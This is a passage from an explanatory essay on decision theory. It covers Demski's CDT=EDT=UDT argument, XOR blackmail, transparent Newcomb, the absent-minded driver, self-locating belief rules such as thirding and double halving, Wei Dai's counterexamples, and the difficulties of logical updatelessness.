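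XOR blackmail is harder to reconcile with the constraint. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a homeowner's house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A perfect predictor knows whether the house has termites and sends her a letter demanding $1,000 if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or she would pay on receiving the letter. Paying does not affect whether the house has termites.

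| Policy on receiving the letter | When the letter comes | Expected loss beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Only if there are no termites | $10,990 |
| Refuse | Only if there are termites | $10,000 |

Refusing is the better policy, but after the letter arrives, the conditional expectation is −$1,000 for paying and −$1,000,000 for refusing, so an EDT agent pays. Physical counterfactuals hold the termites fixed, so under them refusing comes out $1,000 better. If the homeowner is unsure what she will do, the conditional and counterfactual expectations differ and the Dutch book applies to her. She can avoid it by adopting the conditional values, in which case she pays the blackmailer, or by being certain that she will refuse. In 2021, Demski still listed restrictive CDT's handling of this problem as an open question.

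Updateless decision theory, which compares whole policies in advance, recommends one-boxing in transparent Newcomb, paying in counterfactual mugging and refusing in XOR blackmail.

### Being unsure which copy one is

Transparent Newcomb is difficult because the agent assumes that the boxes it sees are real. If the predictor runs a simulation of the agent, an agent looking at two full boxes could be the simulated one. *CDT=EDT=UDT* builds on a framework that treats this as ordinary uncertainty, which Taylor (2016) set out in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*. The world moves from state to state, and in each state the agent makes an observation and acts. It remembers nothing, so it must choose its actions with the same probabilities whenever it makes the same observation. In transparent Newcomb, the simulation and the real choice are two states in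 which the agent makes the same observation.

The agent then needs a rule for self-locating belief, which is belief about where, when or which copy it is. Under thirding, which LessWrong writers call the self-indication assumption (SIA), the probability of being in a state is proportional to the number of times the agent expects to be in it. In transparent Newcomb, an agent whose policy is to one-box sees full boxes once in the simulation and once in reality, so it gives each probability ½. It can now use causal decision theory, asking what would happen if it changed its action only this once:

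| Action | If simulated | If real | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the large box only | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Take both boxes | 100 | 1,100 | 600 |

An agent that always one-boxes therefore keeps its policy. An agent whose policy is to two-box sees full boxes only in the simulation. One-boxing there would give its real copy two full boxes, worth $1,100 instead of $100, so it wants to change its policy. Always one-boxing is the only stable policy.

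Taylor proved that the best policy is always stable in this sense:

1. Take any policy and any observation, and suppose the agent shifts a tiny amount of probability from action b to action a whenever it makes that observation.
2. To find the effect on its expected utility, take each state with that observation, multiply the gain from doing a instead of b once by the number of times the agent expects to be there, and add the results.
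3. Thirding uses the same weights. The shift therefore helps exactly when causal decision theory combined with thirding favours a over b.
4. No shift can improve the best policy, so causal decision theory with thirding never recommends departing from it.

EDT needs a different rule, called double halving, which is a version of the self-sampling assumption (SSA). The agent conditions the probability of each complete history on the observation occurring at least once, then divides that probability equally among the points in the history where it makes the observation. Oesterheld showed in a comment on Taylor's post that the best policy is also stable under EDT with this rule.

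### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, introduced a puzzle that shows why the pairing matters. A driver must leave a highway at the second exit to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads somewhere disastrous, worth 0, and missing both exits leads to a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he continues with probability p at each, his expected payoff is

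4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The expected payoff is highest at p = ⅔, where it equals 4/3. With this plan, he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second with probability ⅔, so thirding gives a probability of 0.6 that he is at the first.

Suppose he reconsiders at an exit, keeps the figure of 0.6, and assumes that whatever he decides now will also apply if he reaches another exit. By this calculation the best p is ⅓, but adopting it would lower his expected payoff to 1. Piccione and Rubinstein found it paradoxical that he would abandon the best plan without having learned anything. The calculation counts his influence over the second exit twice, once as a consequence of his choice at the first and once because he might already be at the second.

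A causal decision theorist assumes that he changes only his present action. Leaving is worth 0.4 · 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 if he is at the first exit, since he will then follow his plan at the second, and 1 if he is at the second. Continuing is therefore worth 0.6 · 2 + 0.4 · 1 = 1.6, the same as leaving, so he has no reason to change his plan. If he used halving instead, he would give the first exit probability ⅔. Continuing would then be worth 5/3 and leaving 4/3, so he would drop the plan. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017), Conitzer finds the same fault in causal decision theorists who are halfers about Sleeping Beauty, because they give too little weight to awakenings in histories with many awakenings.

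An EDT driver who uses double halving treats each p as a choice for both exits. He divides the probability of each history between its exits and then adds the parts together, so his expected payoff is again 4p − 3p², which is highest at p = ⅔. Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, asked whether dividing the probabilities had any purpose. Oesterheld replied that it was mathematically "nonsense" and served only to give EDT the self-locating beliefs that people expect it to have.

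### Wei Dai's correction

Demski concluded in *CDT=EDT=UDT* that the three theories agree when CDT is paired with thirding and EDT with double halving. But the theorems show only that the best policy is stable under both pairings, and other policies may be stable too.

In a comment on the post, Dai changed the driver's payoffs to 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second, and 2 for continuing past both. The driver should obviously always continue. But if his policy is always to leave, he is certain that he is at the first exit. If he continued this once, he would leave at the second exit and get 0, so a causal decision theorist leaves and gets 1. An EDT driver treats his choice as applying at both exits. If he continues with probability p, he expects 1 − p + 2p², which is highest at p = 1, so he always continues and gets 2.

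EDT with double halving has a similar weakness when copies of an agent observe different things. Suppose one copy is in a red room and another is in a blue room, and they receive 2 if both press a button, 1 if neither does, and 0 otherwise. If the policy is never to press, the copy in the red room assumes that the copy in the blue room will still not press, so it doesn't press either. An updateless agent compares whole policies, so both copies press. Dai concluded that updateless decision theory coordinates best, followed by EDT with halving and then causal decision theory with thirding. Demski agreed and added corrections to the post.

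*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) gives a formal counterpart to this ranking. Every best policy is stable for EDT with double halving, and every policy stable for EDT with double halving is also stable for causal decision theory with thirding, but neither converse holds. In the paper's example, EDT can settle on a policy worth 1 when the best is worth 5/4. The weaker theories may still be useful because the best policy can be very hard to compute. An agent can look for policies that are stable for causal decision theory with thirding by making small improvements until no small change seems to help.

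These results also assume that everything that depends on the agent's policy contains a copy of the agent. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) try to remove this assumption in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* In one of their examples, Dorothea faces a prisoner's dilemma with her twin Theodora, who will wake and choose twice, without remembering the first time. Theodora doesn't simulate Dorothea, but her probability of cooperating depends on Dorothea's as it would if she ran three simulations of Dorothea and usually copied the majority. Dorothea can therefore reach the best policy by assigning probability 6/7 to being one of these simulations.

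The method works when everything that depends on the agent's policy changes suitably smoothly as the policy changes. When something jumps suddenly instead, Cooper and colleagues find cases where no reasonable rule for self-locating belief always makes causal decision theory compatible with the best policy. Dorothea's belief is also hard to accept as a belief about where she is, because its main justification is that it leads to the right action.

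### Why stop at one inconsistency?

Demski had previously thought that EDT did badly only because it wasn't updateless, and had treated updatelessness as a separate problem. In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, he questioned this separation. His Dutch book shows that CDT agents are inconsistent over time, but so are EDT agents in problems such as counterfactual mugging. He asked why we should single out the one kind of inconsistency that CDT shows and EDT avoids. His reasons for making the two expectations equal seemed to support updateless decision theory more directly.

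The objection is strong because an agent that keeps to the plan it would have chosen at the start avoids the sure loss without making its expectations equal at the moment of choice. Demski's best reply is that EDT is consistent whenever payoffs depend only on what happens and what the agent actually does, so the constraint is at least well motivated for those problems. This reply doesn't support the constraint in other problems, and XOR blackmail shows that following it there can cost the agent money.

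Demski's older argument from self-knowledge had a related limitation. It treated an observation as something the agent simply knows, which ruled out the possibility that a simulation was deceiving the agent. He hoped to find a version of the theorem for Taylor's framework, but wasn't sure what would happen to the Dutch book there.

A note at the top of *CDT=EDT=UDT* now says that he no longer endorses the direction it advocates, though he still endorses most of its specific observations and would be excited if someone made something like it work. By 2021, he was treating updatelessness as a separate problem again. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* divides decision theory into three parts:

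| Part | Examples |
|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | Newcomb's problem, five-and-ten, Troll Bridge, Death in Damascus |
| Logical updatelessness | XOR blackmail, transparent Newcomb, Parfit's hitchhiker, counterfactual mugging |
| Reasoning with other agents | Prisoner's dilemma, chicken |

In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver rescues someone stranded in a desert only if she predicts that he will pay her once he is safely in town. Demski wrote that only the other two parts would remain if his account of counterfactuals worked and this division was right.

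XOR blackmail tests the division, because requiring conditional and counterfactual expectations to be equal after the letter arrives favours paying. The parts would be more compatible if the agent applied the requirement to whole policies before observing anything. The homeowner's conditional and counterfactual expected losses could then both be $10,990 for paying and $10,000 for refusing. Demski's posts don't develop such a theory.

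### What an updateless agent should ignore

Demski had many reservations about logical updatelessness but still considered it the best hope for the second group of problems. Updateless decision theory requires fixed starting beliefs, which is hard to reconcile with logical induction, where an agent improves its beliefs as it thinks. Suppose the predictor in counterfactual mugging uses the trillionth digit of π instead of a coin, treating an even digit as heads. Before calculating the digit, the agent would want to commit itself to paying if it is even. It must then keep choosing as though the digit could be odd, even after proving otherwise. But in most other situations it should use what it has proved, and an agent that relied only on its earliest beliefs would keep repeating the mistakes in them.

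A defender of updatelessness can reply that the agent never needs to avoid learning. It can learn the digit and then respond as its earlier self would have wanted, which usually means using the knowledge. This is a good answer when the earlier self understood the situation, but it is less helpful when that self knew almost nothing and still had to decide which later discoveries should affect its choices. Agents with different starting beliefs will also make that decision differently.

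The game of chicken shows how this can go wrong between agents. If one driver waits to see what the other does and swerves when necessary, the other gains by committing to drive straight. Each therefore has a reason to commit first, before considering what the other is likely to do, because considering it might lead that driver to give way. If both commit, they crash. Demski made the same connection in 2021, warning that logical updatelessness could cause serious problems for reasoning with other agents.

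One compromise is to ignore observations but make full use of calculations. Such an agent would pay when the predictor tosses a coin, would one-box in transparent Newcomb, and would never have a reason to avoid thinking. But it would refuse to pay in the version that uses π instead of a coin, and agents that follow a different rule might exploit it by committing before they had thought things through.
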